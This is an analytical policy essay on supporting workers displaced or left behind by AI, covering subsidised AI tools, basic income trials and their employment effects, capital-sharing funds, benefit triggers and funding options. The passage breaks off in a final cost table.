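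*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same website to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The scheme's effect therefore depends on how many people use it. A clerk who gets the tool before other applicants may gain an interview, but if everyone gets it, employers will judge applicants by other means, such as references or a practical test. A job centre might help her more by arranging a short work placement that gives her a recent reference.

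Bob Emploi, a French job-search advice website, had no measurable effect on whether people had a job after 18 months. It used data about the person and the labour market to suggest better search methods and new occupations or places to try. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022) tested it among 212,277 jobseekers by inviting a random group of them to use it. Users adopted some of the tips and made slightly more use of public employment services, but there was no sign that they had widened their search.

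Bob Emploi was much less capable than today's chatbots, which can also draft applications and practise interviews with the user. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about replacing job coaches with software. People can ignore a website, whereas claimants in the Rhode Island trial risked losing their benefits if they did not meet a coach.

### Free computers and cheap broadband

Governments and charities have tried to close earlier technology gaps by giving people equipment. *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren* (Fairlie and Robinson, 2013) reports an experiment with 1,123 pupils in California who had no computer at home. A random half received one. They used computers much more than the other pupils, but their grades, test scores and attendance were no better.

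A smaller trial is a closer parallel for workers because it followed adults' earnings. Fairlie and Bahr (2018) used California's unemployment insurance earnings records to track fewer than 300 community college students for seven years after half of them received free computers. They found no evidence that the computers raised earnings, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest gain. In ordinary survey data, people with home computers earned considerably more than people without. That gap probably reflected who bought computers, like the higher pay of Danish chatbot users.

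Cheap broadband had better results. From 2011 the American cable company Comcast offered internet access for about $10 a month to low-income families with children at school. Zuo (2021), in *Wired and Hired*, compared areas that Comcast served with areas it did not, and found that the offer raised employment, earnings and labour force participation among eligible people and reduced their unemployment. An internet connection may have helped more than a computer because people needed it to find and apply for jobs. A paid AI account is less essential, since almost no employer requires applicants to have one.

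*The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) studied a public programme in Norway that brought broadband to firms in different places at different times. It found that broadband improved the pay and job prospects of skilled workers but worsened those of unskilled workers, because firms used it to replace some routine tasks. Giving every workplace AI could likewise help an accountant but eliminate a clerk's job.

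### Falling prices and the best models

A government that waits may be able to buy the same tools for much less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

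At the average rate, a service that costs €240 this year would cost about €18 next year and less than €2 the year after, if suppliers passed on the full saving. Subscription prices have not fallen like this. Companies have tended to keep the monthly price steady and offer better models instead. Free versions have also improved, and can now do things that no paid chatbot could do a few years ago.

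Falling prices make a permanent subsidy for basic chatbots hard to justify, but access remains unequal. Large firms can pay for the newest models and run many AI agents for hours on a single project, which costs far more than a personal subscription covers. As older models get cheaper, these firms move on to better ones, so the gap may last even as everyone's tools improve.

How much someone needs the latest AI model depends on their job. A model from last year is probably good enough to turn a care worker's rough notes into a tidy record, but a freelance programmer who competes with firms using the best models could lose work by being a year behind. A public scheme could therefore give most people an inexpensive tool and give larger allowances to those who can show they need them, such as people starting a software business.

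### Relying on one supplier

OpenAI has compared AI to electricity and called it a "global utility". In many countries, a regulator limits what electricity companies can charge households, but no such limit applies to chatbots. When a Maltese user's free year ends, they will have to pay whatever the company then charges, go back to a free version or change supplier. By then, they may have a year of saved conversations and working habits built around one product, which makes it harder to leave.

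Malta lowers this risk a little by offering a choice between OpenAI and Microsoft, and Singapore lowers it further by offering a longer list. Shorter contracts would also help a government benefit from falling prices. The contract could require suppliers to let users take their data with them and to charge the government only for months in which someone uses the account. This last condition matters because many licences go unused. If only 40% of people used a €240 subscription regularly, each regular user would cost the government €600.

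Public institutions could instead run their own systems. California's community colleges and the University of California are discussing whether to expand theirs while continuing to work with commercial providers, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*. Running their own systems gives institutions more control over data and prices, but it requires skilled staff, and the models may be weaker than the best commercial ones. This option suits a large university better than a small employer, such as a care home with 40 employees.

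### Paying for tools through employers

Some governments provide AI tools to public employees at work instead of to individuals at home. In June 2026, California negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for its state agencies, StateScoop reports. Min reports in *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens* that Anthropic has also announced a project that gives all teachers in Iceland access to Claude for lesson planning and administrative work. Lin lists both education and public administration as AI-poor.

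Unlike a worker with a personal account, an employer can check that the tool protects confidential records, connect it to existing software and give staff paid time to learn it. It can also encourage them to use the tool, which the Danish survey suggests is important. Self-employed people and people between jobs would still need a personal account.

In the invented region with 1,000 social care workers, 200 had suitable tasks but no approved tool, and another 100 had a tool but no training. If an approved tool costs €240 a year per person and an hour of paid training costs €15 in wages, tools for the 200 would cost €48,000 and ten hours of training for all 300 would cost €45,000. The total is €93,000, compared with €240,000 to give all 1,000 workers a tool but no training.

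The real cost would probably be higher, because software that handles medical records has to meet stricter rules than an ordinary chatbot, and a home that still uses paper forms may need to buy tablets. A government that funds social care could pay for the software and tablets through its contracts with the homes, and check after six months whether staff use the tools. It would also need to check whether records are more accurate and whether staff spend more time with residents, because the tool may improve the care worker's job without raising his pay.

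## Setting an income floor

An income floor is a regular cash payment that keeps a person's income above a set level whether or not they work. It could reach the care worker and the freelance translator, whom unemployment insurance leaves out, because recipients would not have to show that they had lost a job or that AI was the cause. Lin's basic income is the version paid to everyone.

### Three ways to design a floor

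One formula covers the main designs:

Payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings, but never less than zero

The guarantee is the amount a person with no earnings receives. The withdrawal rate is the share of each dollar earned that the government deducts from the payment. This rate is zero for a universal payment and 100% for the strictest form of means-tested guarantee, which tops up people's earnings to the guaranteed amount. A negative income tax has a rate in between. The table uses a guarantee of $1,000 a month and a rate of 50% for the negative income tax.

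| Monthly earnings | Universal payment | Means-tested guarantee | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $800 | $1,000 | $200 | $600 |
| $2,600 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who earns $800 from a part-time job ends up with $1,800 under the universal payment, $1,400 under the negative income tax and $1,000 under the means-tested guarantee. Under the guarantee, she would also have $1,000 if she didn't work, so the job adds nothing to her income.

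The shop worker, who earns $600 a week, or $2,600 a month, seems to do best from the universal payment only if the tax needed to fund it is ignored. If the government adds a 20% tax on all income, he pays $520 more in tax each month and comes out $480 ahead. A negative income tax with a 20% withdrawal rate would leave him in the same position.

In practice, a universal payment comes every month in the same amount, while a negative income tax payment depends on recent earnings. A freelancer may not know those earnings until clients pay, so some payments would be late or wrong.

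### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion. That is more than the federal government collects in individual income tax. But this is the gross cost, and many people would return much of their payment in tax. The net cost is the amount that moves from people who lose overall to people who gain. The next table compares the gross and net costs using invented incomes and the same 20% tax, which raises just enough to cover the payments.

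| Group of adults | Average income | Payment | Extra tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid fifth | $5,000 | $12,000 | $1,000 | +$11,000 |
| Second fifth | $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| Middle fifth | $40,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | +$4,000 |
| Fourth fifth | $70,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 | −$2,000 |
| Highest-paid fifth | $165,000 | $12,000 | $33,000 | −$21,000 |

Each fifth contains 54 million people, so the three groups that gain receive a total of about $1.2 trillion. This net cost is less than 40% of the gross cost. Supporters of a basic income often prefer the net figure because it measures how much money changes hands. But the gross figure determines the tax rate, and everyone in the table, including people who gain overall, keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn.

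Closing existing programmes would not save much unless the government closed the largest ones. Unemployment insurance benefits come to only about 1% of the gross cost of the income floor. Replacing Social Security pensions would save far more, but many pensioners already receive over $1,000 a month and would be worse off.

Lin argues that debates about funding overlook what governments spend on the effects of poverty, such as crime and poor health. Lin points to Mincome, a guaranteed income experiment in 1970s Canada that researchers have linked to a fall in crime. Savings on problems like these would reduce the cost of an income floor, but Lin does not estimate by how much.

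### The 4% who would stop working

A common objection to a basic income is that people would stop working. Lin responds with a "2016 Neopolis study" of more than 10,000 participants, in which 4% stopped working after receiving a basic income and 7% cut their hours.

The 4% appears to come from an opinion poll. In April 2016, the Berlin company Dalia Research asked 10,000 people across the European Union's 28 countries how a basic income would affect their work, according to BIEN (2016), an international network that studies and promotes basic income. tbd*'s *64% of Europeans in Favor of Basic Income* (2016) reports that only 4% said they would stop working and 34% said it would change nothing. The year, sample size and 4% all match Lin's description, but nobody in the poll had received any money.

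People are not very good at predicting what they would do with an income they have never had. They may also judge themselves kindly, since 43% of the same respondents feared that a basic income would encourage people to stop working. According to The Independent, the poll described a payment that would cover all basic needs and replace other social security. Its results are useful evidence of public support, since 64% said they would vote for the policy, but a trial is a much better guide to how people behave.

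### Trials in the United States, Finland and Germany

Three trials that chose recipients at random give a better idea of what people do with the money.

| | United States | Finland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or modest household incomes | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, most of them in work |
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €560 a month | €1,200 a month |
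| Duration | 3 years, from November 2020 | 2 years, 2017 and 2018 | 3 years, from June 2021 |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | Other people on the same unemployment benefit | 1,580 similar people who received no basic income |

The research organisation OpenResearch ran the American trial in Texas and Illinois. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed it because he believed AI might make some form of basic income necessary, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The payments raised the average participant's household income by about 40%.

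Recipients worked a little less. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, estimate that the payments lowered the share of recipients in work by 3.9 percentage points and their working time by one to two hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' income fell by about $1,800 a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers found no increase in time on child care or self-improvement.

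Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, objects to the conclusion that the money made people less productive. He runs UpTogether, a non-profit that manages cash programmes, and rightly stresses that the fall in hours, about 5%, was slight. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the aim, because an extra hour with friends benefits the person who has it, even though it adds nothing to tax revenue.

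The German results were milder. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found no change in the share of people in work. About 3% of recipients seemed to move from full-time to part-time jobs, and reported hours fell by 1.3 a week, but both changes could be due to chance. The trial could rule out a fall in employment of more than five percentage points, but it was too small to rule out a fall the size of the American one, so the two results do not conflict.

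Finland instead tested a basic income that replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size, so recipients were no richer until they found a job, when they kept the payment on top of their wages. Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that this cut the share of pay lost to tax and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points for someone who took a full-time job. Even so, employment did not differ between recipients and the control group in the first year, and recipients worked only six more days in the second, according to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*. New unemployment rules in 2018 affected the two groups differently, so the basic income may not have caused even that gain.

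The payments did more for wellbeing in Europe than in the United States. Kela, the agency that ran the Finnish trial, found in *Basic income experiment* (2020) that recipients reported greater economic security and better mental wellbeing. In Germany, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found clear improvements in recipients' mental health and life satisfaction. American recipients also felt better in the first year, but by the second year they felt no better than the comparison group.

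### Does cash help people retrain or change sector?

Lin also expects a basic income to help workers in sectors with little AI retrain or move. If that is right, recipients should study more, change jobs more often or end up in better jobs.

The evidence that an income floor leads people to study more is weak. American recipients were no more likely to earn a degree. Those in their twenties may have studied a little more, but older recipients seem to have studied slightly less. In Germany, the share of people in education or training rose by 2.6 percentage points, but there were so few recipients that the true effect could be anything from a small fall to a rise of about eight points.

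The evidence on changing jobs is more discouraging. Recipients in Bernhard and colleagues' study were slightly more likely to stay with the same employer, though this could be chance. The researchers had expected them to move to more pleasant jobs. Recipients also sent about one job application every six months, while the comparison group sent 1.5. American recipients were more likely to look for work but seem to have applied for fewer jobs. When out of work, they stayed out for an average of 0.8 months longer than people without the payments, who averaged 7.8 months.

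The longer searches did not lead to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about training at work, scheduling, discrimination and satisfaction, and found no improvement in job quality. They could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who started one did not clearly rise.

One likely reason is that $1,000 a month is too little for many people to stop work and study. It would replace less than 40% of the shop worker's wages, and he would still have to pay for the course and extra childcare. American recipients also spent nearly all the money as it arrived, so few built up savings for a long course.

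These trials are an imperfect test of Lin's argument because they did not target people in jobs with few AI tools, and both the American and the German payments began before ChatGPT appeared. Workers who see AI changing the job they would move into next may have a stronger reason to retrain than workers had in 2021. Still, the trials give little reason to expect that cash alone would move many workers into better-equipped sectors. A government that wants more people to retrain would probably do better to pay for good courses and give people a living allowance while they take them.

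### What temporary trials cannot show

Many smaller American pilots report better employment results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which together paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest trials they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points.

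The large trials are more reliable. Half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer, and the average trial lost track of 37% of its participants. If people who found work were more or less likely than others to keep answering surveys, the results would be wrong. Surveys can also miss part of the effect. In the American trial, the survey alone showed employment falling by 2.2 percentage points, while state payroll records showed a fall of 6.6. The estimate of 3.9 combines the two. Payroll records are also incomplete because they miss most freelance work.

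Even a large trial is a poor guide to a permanent scheme. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep a steady job. In the American trial, the effect on work grew over time and then shrank near the end, when recipients did more to find a job. A permanent payment might therefore reduce work more than the trial did. It might also encourage more people to retrain, because they could count on the money through a long course and a slow start in a new career.

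Trials also leave out taxes. Donors and research funders covered the American and German payments, so recipients gained $1,000 or €1,200 without paying an extra 20% tax on their wages. Bernhard and colleagues warn that their findings might not hold if a whole country received the money, and that the results would depend on which taxes funded it.

A national scheme could also change wages. If millions of people each worked an hour less, employers short of staff might have to pay more. *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, argues that a basic income would also strengthen workers' bargaining position because they could more easily refuse a bad job. A trial with 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million people cannot show how a national scheme would affect wages.

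Alaska comes closest to a permanent universal payment. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. Bernhard and colleagues cite research by Jones and Marinescu that found no effect on employment and a 1.8-point rise in part-time work. These findings are reassuring about small payments, but the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, less than a seventh of $12,000.

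### If most income goes to the owners of capital

An income floor that works today could become inadequate if AI takes over most work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares ways of sharing income in an economy where AI does every essential task. It argues that only policies that share income from physical capital, such as computer chips and robots, would reduce inequality for long.

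They reason that production needs both thinking, by people or by AI, and physical equipment. Neither is much use without the other, so the scarcer one earns most of the income. Suppose a delivery company has ten vans and can copy its AI driver a thousand times at almost no cost. It will pay a great deal for another van and almost nothing for another driver, human or AI. Growiec and colleagues expect the same across the economy, with equipment eventually earning nearly all income and wages almost none.

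Such a shift would increase inequality because capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

A cash basic income also works in the paper's model if a tax on capital pays for it and the payment rises with capital income. The invented example below shows why both conditions matter. Average income per adult triples, but wages fall from 60% of total income to 10%.

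| Yearly amount per adult | Today | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Income from capital | $40,000 | $270,000 |
| Basic income fixed at today's level | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Basic income from a 20% tax on wages | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Basic income from a 30% tax on capital income | $12,000 | $81,000 |

All three payments start at $1,000 a month. The fixed payment falls from 12% to 4% of average income, and the wage-linked payment halves just as people need it more. Only the payment linked to capital income grows with the economy. Revenue from a tax on AI software would also shrink, because Growiec and colleagues expect software to become so plentiful that it earns a tiny share of income.

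The alternative is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through a public fund that owns shares in large companies. It can give people the same income as a well-designed capital tax, and the payments grow automatically with the companies' profits. Owners who pay a yearly tax, by contrast, have a reason to lobby for a basic income that grows slowly. People must not be able to sell their shares in the fund, or those short of money would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.

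Both policies are vulnerable if owners can move their capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income would probably need international coordination, and that basic capital would also work better with it. They draw on *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024), a simulation by Benzell and Ye for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

Altman has also moved towards shared ownership. In 2016 he called for trials of basic income, but his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by annual taxes of 2.5% on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of private land. Every adult would receive a share of the fund. His later idea of universal basic compute would also give people part of an asset instead of a fixed sum of money.

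But a fund takes a long time to build. One that owned $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4% a year would give each American adult about $148 a year. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would require a fund of about $81 trillion. A clerk who is behind on her rent needs money now, so for many years a fund could supplement unemployment benefits but not replace them.

The case for sharing capital also depends on how far automation goes. If some essential tasks still need people, Growiec and colleagues expect wages to keep a stable share of income, because human work remains scarce. Their framework predicts the direction of change but not its size or timing. This uncertainty favors starting a modest fund early, since the fund would still pay a dividend if full automation never came. It does less to justify delaying help for people who are already losing income.

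### Jobs and targeted help as alternatives

Some critics of basic income object that work gives people a structure to their day, contact with others and a recognised role, as well as pay. Kasy and Lehner take this objection seriously in their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, although Kasy also worked on the German basic income trial. They describe a pilot in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl that guaranteed a job to residents who had been unemployed for at least nine months.

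Almost everyone who received an offer took the job. Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared compared with similar towns, and participants reported more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. The net public cost was about €220 per participant per month, because the government saved on benefits and collected more tax. Evidence from one small town cannot show whether a government could create useful jobs for thousands of laid-off office workers, but the results suggest that many long-term unemployed people want a job as well as money. Kasy and Lehner therefore see a job guarantee and a basic income as complements that suit different people.

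Another objection is that targeted help achieves more per dollar. Manning and Aguirre estimate that 6.1 million exposed workers would find it hard to adapt. Paying only those workers $12,000 a year would cost about $73 billion, roughly 2% of the gross cost of paying every adult. The OpenResearch trial gave each recipient $36,000 over three years, slightly more than the cost per participant of the most expensive industry-specific training programme that raised earnings in randomised trials. The evidence that good training leads to better-paid work is much stronger than the evidence that cash does.

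Targeting also leaves people out. The translator might work in a listed occupation but fail a test designed for employees, and many people who qualify for benefits never apply. A universal payment avoids both problems. It also carries less stigma, and officials do not need to monitor how people live or search for work. But these advantages do not require giving $1,000 a month to people with high incomes. A negative income tax could reach the translator at a lower gross cost if the tax office could track her earnings and pay her without a complicated application.

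### What a floor would do for the four workers

A negative income tax suits the translator particularly well because payments increase as earnings fall, even if the decline is gradual. Suppose AI reduces her earnings from $3,000 a month to $800. With a monthly guarantee of $1,000 and a 50% withdrawal rate, her payment would rise from nothing to $600. She would not have to close her business or prove why her clients were sending less work. However, the payment would replace only about a quarter of her lost income and would not restore her lost work.

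The clerk earned $800 a week and is out of work for 30 weeks, so she loses $24,000 in pay. A universal payment would give her about $6,900 over that time. But she would also have received it while she was working, so her income would still fall by $800 a week. She could end up worse off if the government abolished unemployment insurance to help pay for the floor, because a benefit of 40% of her pay for 26 weeks comes to about $8,300, or $1,400 more than the floor.

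The shop worker's 26-week course would cost him $24,500 in all. A $2,500 voucher and six months of universal payments would still leave him $16,000 short. If he kept working first and saved his whole after-tax gain of $480 a month, he would need almost three years to cover the rest. The payment would be more useful if he studied part-time, because it could cover the childcare and let him turn down some evening shifts.

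The care worker would receive a universal payment even though he has kept his job. He could spend it on an evening course or a better phone, and he could leave more easily if conditions at the home got worse. But he could not use it to replace the paper records his employer has chosen to keep, even though a year of payments to him would cost as much as dozens of approved AI accounts at €240 each.

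## Deciding when programmes start, who pays and how to test them

Estimates of American job losses from AI range from a few thousand to half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026). Governments have to prepare without knowing which estimate is closer to the truth, so they could do far too much or far too little. They might give every adult a basic income when only a few thousand jobs are lost, or add a few weeks of unemployment insurance when half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear.

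Waiting can leave workers without help because programmes take time to build. In 2020 Congress created new benefits within weeks, but some states took months to pay them. But acting early can waste money, for example on subsidies for an occupation that turns out to be safe. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This argument is easiest to accept for measures that are useful in any case, such as better claims software, which would help the office clerk whether she lost her job to AI or to a recession. Under a staged plan, governments start these measures now and hold larger ones until conditions get worse.

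### Marinescu's two programmes

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes two programmes that would run side by side. AI Adjustment Insurance would give longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance to workers displaced by AI. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount of cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and governments could raise the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy.

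Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, includes both because the right kind of help depends on how long unemployment lasts. If AI raises unemployment briefly, insurance can support people while they move to industries that are hiring. If jobs stay scarce for years, a guaranteed income makes more sense than a temporary benefit. Marinescu adds that generous support usually discourages work only a little, and that this effect matters less when there are few jobs.

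Even a small dividend is expensive. Paying $50 a month to 270 million American adults would cost $162 billion a year, nearly five times what regular unemployment insurance paid out in 2025. Raising the payment to $1,000 a month would cost 20 times as much, and a tax that covered the smaller payment might fall far short of covering the larger one. But by then the government would have a working payment system, which it lacked for freelancers in 2020.

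A different weakness of the insurance, and of other schemes reserved for people displaced by AI, is that officials would have to establish why each job disappeared.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026, Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models, published a framework that ties policy to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). Brookings describes it as the first economic policy framework from a leading AI developer.

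| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | About 5% | Investment accounts for more people, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff, training linked to employers, better job matching |
| 2. Recession-level | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for badly hit industries, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job, rules or incentives to slow job losses |
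| 3. Transformative | Above historical peaks | Still longer benefits that move towards one flat amount, larger wage insurance, more public spending on work such as care and teaching, possibly a basic income or public investment fund |

The investment accounts would build on those the federal government has begun to open for newborns. Anthropic would add young adults and workers in exposed occupations first, then everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or relocate, and some of the funding could come as shares in AI companies.

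The accounts are in the first tier because investments take time to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 after ten years but only $1,100 after two. A clerk who lost her job two years from now would have little more than a week's pay in her account. Anthropic accepts that the accounts do not cushion losses that come soon.

The second tier goes further than most plans, because Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage how fast firms replace workers. It wants the same rules for every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. In the third tier, benefits would gradually stop depending on past wages. Anthropic argues that paying people in proportion to their old salaries becomes harder to justify when they have been out of work for years.

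The framework leaves much undecided about moving between tiers. It treats unemployment as the main signal and recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and workers' share of national income, but it does not set thresholds for these other measures or specify what should happen at 7% unemployment. The term "historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. If governments chose the higher figure, tens of millions of people might wait a long time for help.

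Anthropic has a financial interest in these choices. Taxpayers would fund most of the first tier, while new taxes on AI use appear only in the third, as possibilities that Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate. But it also asks governments to make AI developers, including itself, report how customers use their products and how this affects workers, and says it is willing to pay its fair share. Governments can use the tiers as a starting point, but they should decide for themselves when AI companies begin to pay.

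### What workers who keep their jobs would get

Neither plan would give the care worker an AI tool. The Digital Dividend would reach him, and $50 a month would cover a personal subscription, but his employer could go on using paper forms. Anthropic's tax credits would go to firms that adopt AI and move their staff into new roles, so a care home that has not adopted AI would not qualify. His job has low exposure to AI, so he would also have to wait for an investment account until coverage became universal.

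The shop worker would do somewhat better under Anthropic's plan, because he could use his account for a course without first losing his job. The freelance translator would do better under Marinescu's, because she would receive the dividend no matter how little work her clients sent, while Anthropic's plan would extend support to underemployed people only in the third tier.

Anthropic also asks employers to build training into their use of AI, and offers training to its business customers. That helps people whose employers already buy AI. To reach others, a government would have to fund tools and paid practice time as part of either plan.

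### How automatic triggers fail

An automatic trigger starts or extends a benefit when an indicator passes a set level, so that workers don't have to wait for Congress. The United States has had one since 1970 in its Extended Benefits programme. Under the basic rule, a state pays extra weeks when two conditions hold:

- At least 5% of insured workers have been drawing regular benefits over the past 13 weeks.
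- That share is at least 20% higher than its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

The first condition penalises workers in states where few unemployed people receive benefits. At 10% unemployment, roughly 6% of workers would draw benefits in a state with Minnesota's 2024 recipiency rate, but fewer than 1% would in a state with Kentucky's. The extra weeks would start only in the first state. In a real recession, layoffs would raise both shares, but the gap would probably remain.

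The second condition can end help too soon. Suppose the share of workers drawing benefits doubles from 3% to 6% and stays there. In the third year, the average for the previous two years is also 6%, so the extra weeks stop even though just as many people need them. States can adopt other triggers that partly fix these faults, but not all have. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states.

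A trigger based on total unemployment avoids the problem of low take-up, but it can still miss local job losses. If 1,000 people lose their jobs in a town of 10,000 workers, the town's unemployment rate rises by 10 percentage points. In a state with two million workers, the same losses add only 0.05 points. Large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so a state could use those notices to send money and job coaches to a town before its unemployment rate rises.

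Tying a trigger to job losses from AI is harder still. Alex Bores, a New York politician who was running for Congress, has proposed a dividend that would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). He compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. An insurer can see whether a house has burned down, but economists disagree about whether AI has already cost people jobs. Anthropic cites weaker job growth among young workers in exposed occupations as early evidence. The Argument objects that this slowdown began immediately after ChatGPT's release, before companies knew how to use it, so other changes in the economy may explain it.

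### Two indicators in November 2026

The latest American figures show that whether a programme starts depends heavily on the choice of indicator. The table shows the results of applying two rules to these figures, the 8.5% unemployment threshold from Senator Wyden's bill and a hypothetical rule based on pay.

| Indicator | Rule | November 2026 | Would help start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 8.5% or higher | 4.0% | No |
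| Change in hourly pay after inflation | Below zero over the year | About −0.7% | Yes |

The unemployment rate looks healthy, but it fell partly because people stopped looking for work. It also counts the translator as employed if she still works a few hours a week. The rate is even further from Anthropic's second tier, which is set at about 10%.

The pay rule detects a loss that unemployment figures miss, but it cannot show whether AI held down wages or something else pushed up prices. It would also have triggered payments for much of 2022, when prices rose faster than wages but employers were short of staff and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

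Governments should probably start payments automatically when unemployment is high, because high unemployment justifies help regardless of its cause. When real pay falls, they could instead require officials to investigate and report within a month or two. If officials found that pay had fallen mainly in occupations exposed to AI, they could offer those workers training or tools while they still had jobs.

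### Who pays, and when the money comes in

Each source of money puts the cost on different people, and some sources shrink just as more people need help.

| Source | Who mainly bears the cost | Does revenue rise with need? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll contributions | Employers at first, then often workers through lower pay | No, it falls as jobs disappear |
| Higher rates for employers that lay people off | Those employers, up to a cap | Partly, but usually after the layoffs |
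| Taxes on digital firms or AI use | Owners of AI companies and customers who use AI | Yes, if spending on AI keeps growing |
| Taxes on capital | Mainly owners of shares and other assets | Yes, if AI raises profits, but not in a market slump |
| General taxation | Most taxpayers, now or later | No, but a government can borrow |

If unemployment rose from 4% to 10%, two and a half times as many people would need benefits and 6% fewer people would be working. Contributions per worker would have to rise to almost 2.7 times their old level to cover the cost. A reserve fund can cover the difference in a short recession, but not if unemployment stays at 10%. The federal payroll tax also takes a larger share of low earnings, because it applies only to the first $7,000 of pay. The $42 maximum is 0.3% of pay for a part-timer earning $14,000 and 0.04% for a developer earning $104,000.

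Charging employers higher rates after layoffs makes them bear some of the cost they cause. AI Frontiers points out that caps on these rates let firms with many layoffs pay less than their laid-off workers draw in benefits. A higher cap would fix that, but it would also give employers more reason to contest claims. A firm that replaces people with AI by leaving vacancies unfilled would still pay nothing extra.

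AI Frontiers also proposes larger contributions from companies that use a lot of AI, but acknowledges that this might discourage small businesses from adopting it. That would be a serious drawback, because employers such as care homes with tight budgets need encouragement to buy approved tools. Exempting small users would reduce this risk.

The effect of a tax on AI use also depends on whether the government taxes revenue or tokens, the small chunks of text by which many AI companies charge. Suppose the price is $10 per million tokens and the government adds a fixed tax of $1, or 10%. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of a given level of performance, it would drop to 77 cents, less than the tax. A 10% tax on AI companies' revenue would stay in proportion to prices, but it would raise less money if usage grew more slowly than prices fell.

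Taxes on capital would be a suitable source of funding if income made a lasting shift from wages to profits. Anthropic notes that American taxes on labour are substantially higher than taxes on capital, so such a shift would leave the government with a smaller share of the economy. For example, if $100 of income moved from wages taxed at 25% to profits taxed at 10%, revenue would fall from $25 to $10. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* adds that companies can write off AI investments against tax but pay extra taxes when they hire. It proposes limiting these write-offs when AI leads to less work for people. Officials would then have to work out how AI had affected jobs at each firm, so it would be simpler to narrow the gap between taxes on labour and capital for all investment.

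Borrowing is a sensible way to pay for a temporary rise in benefits, because the government can repay the debt once people are back at work, but it is less suitable for a permanent dividend. Payroll contributions can continue to fund ordinary insurance, preferably charged on more than the first $7,000 of pay, while taxes on profits and other capital income would better suit lasting payments.

### What $10 billion buys

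The number of people a government could reach with $10 billion varies widely with the price per person. The last row of the table assumes a price within the $8,000 to $35,000 range for the industry-specific programmes that did well in trials.

| Type of help | Cost per person | People reached |
|---|---|---|
| Training voucher | $2,500 | 4 million |
| AI subscription for a year | $240 | About 42 million |
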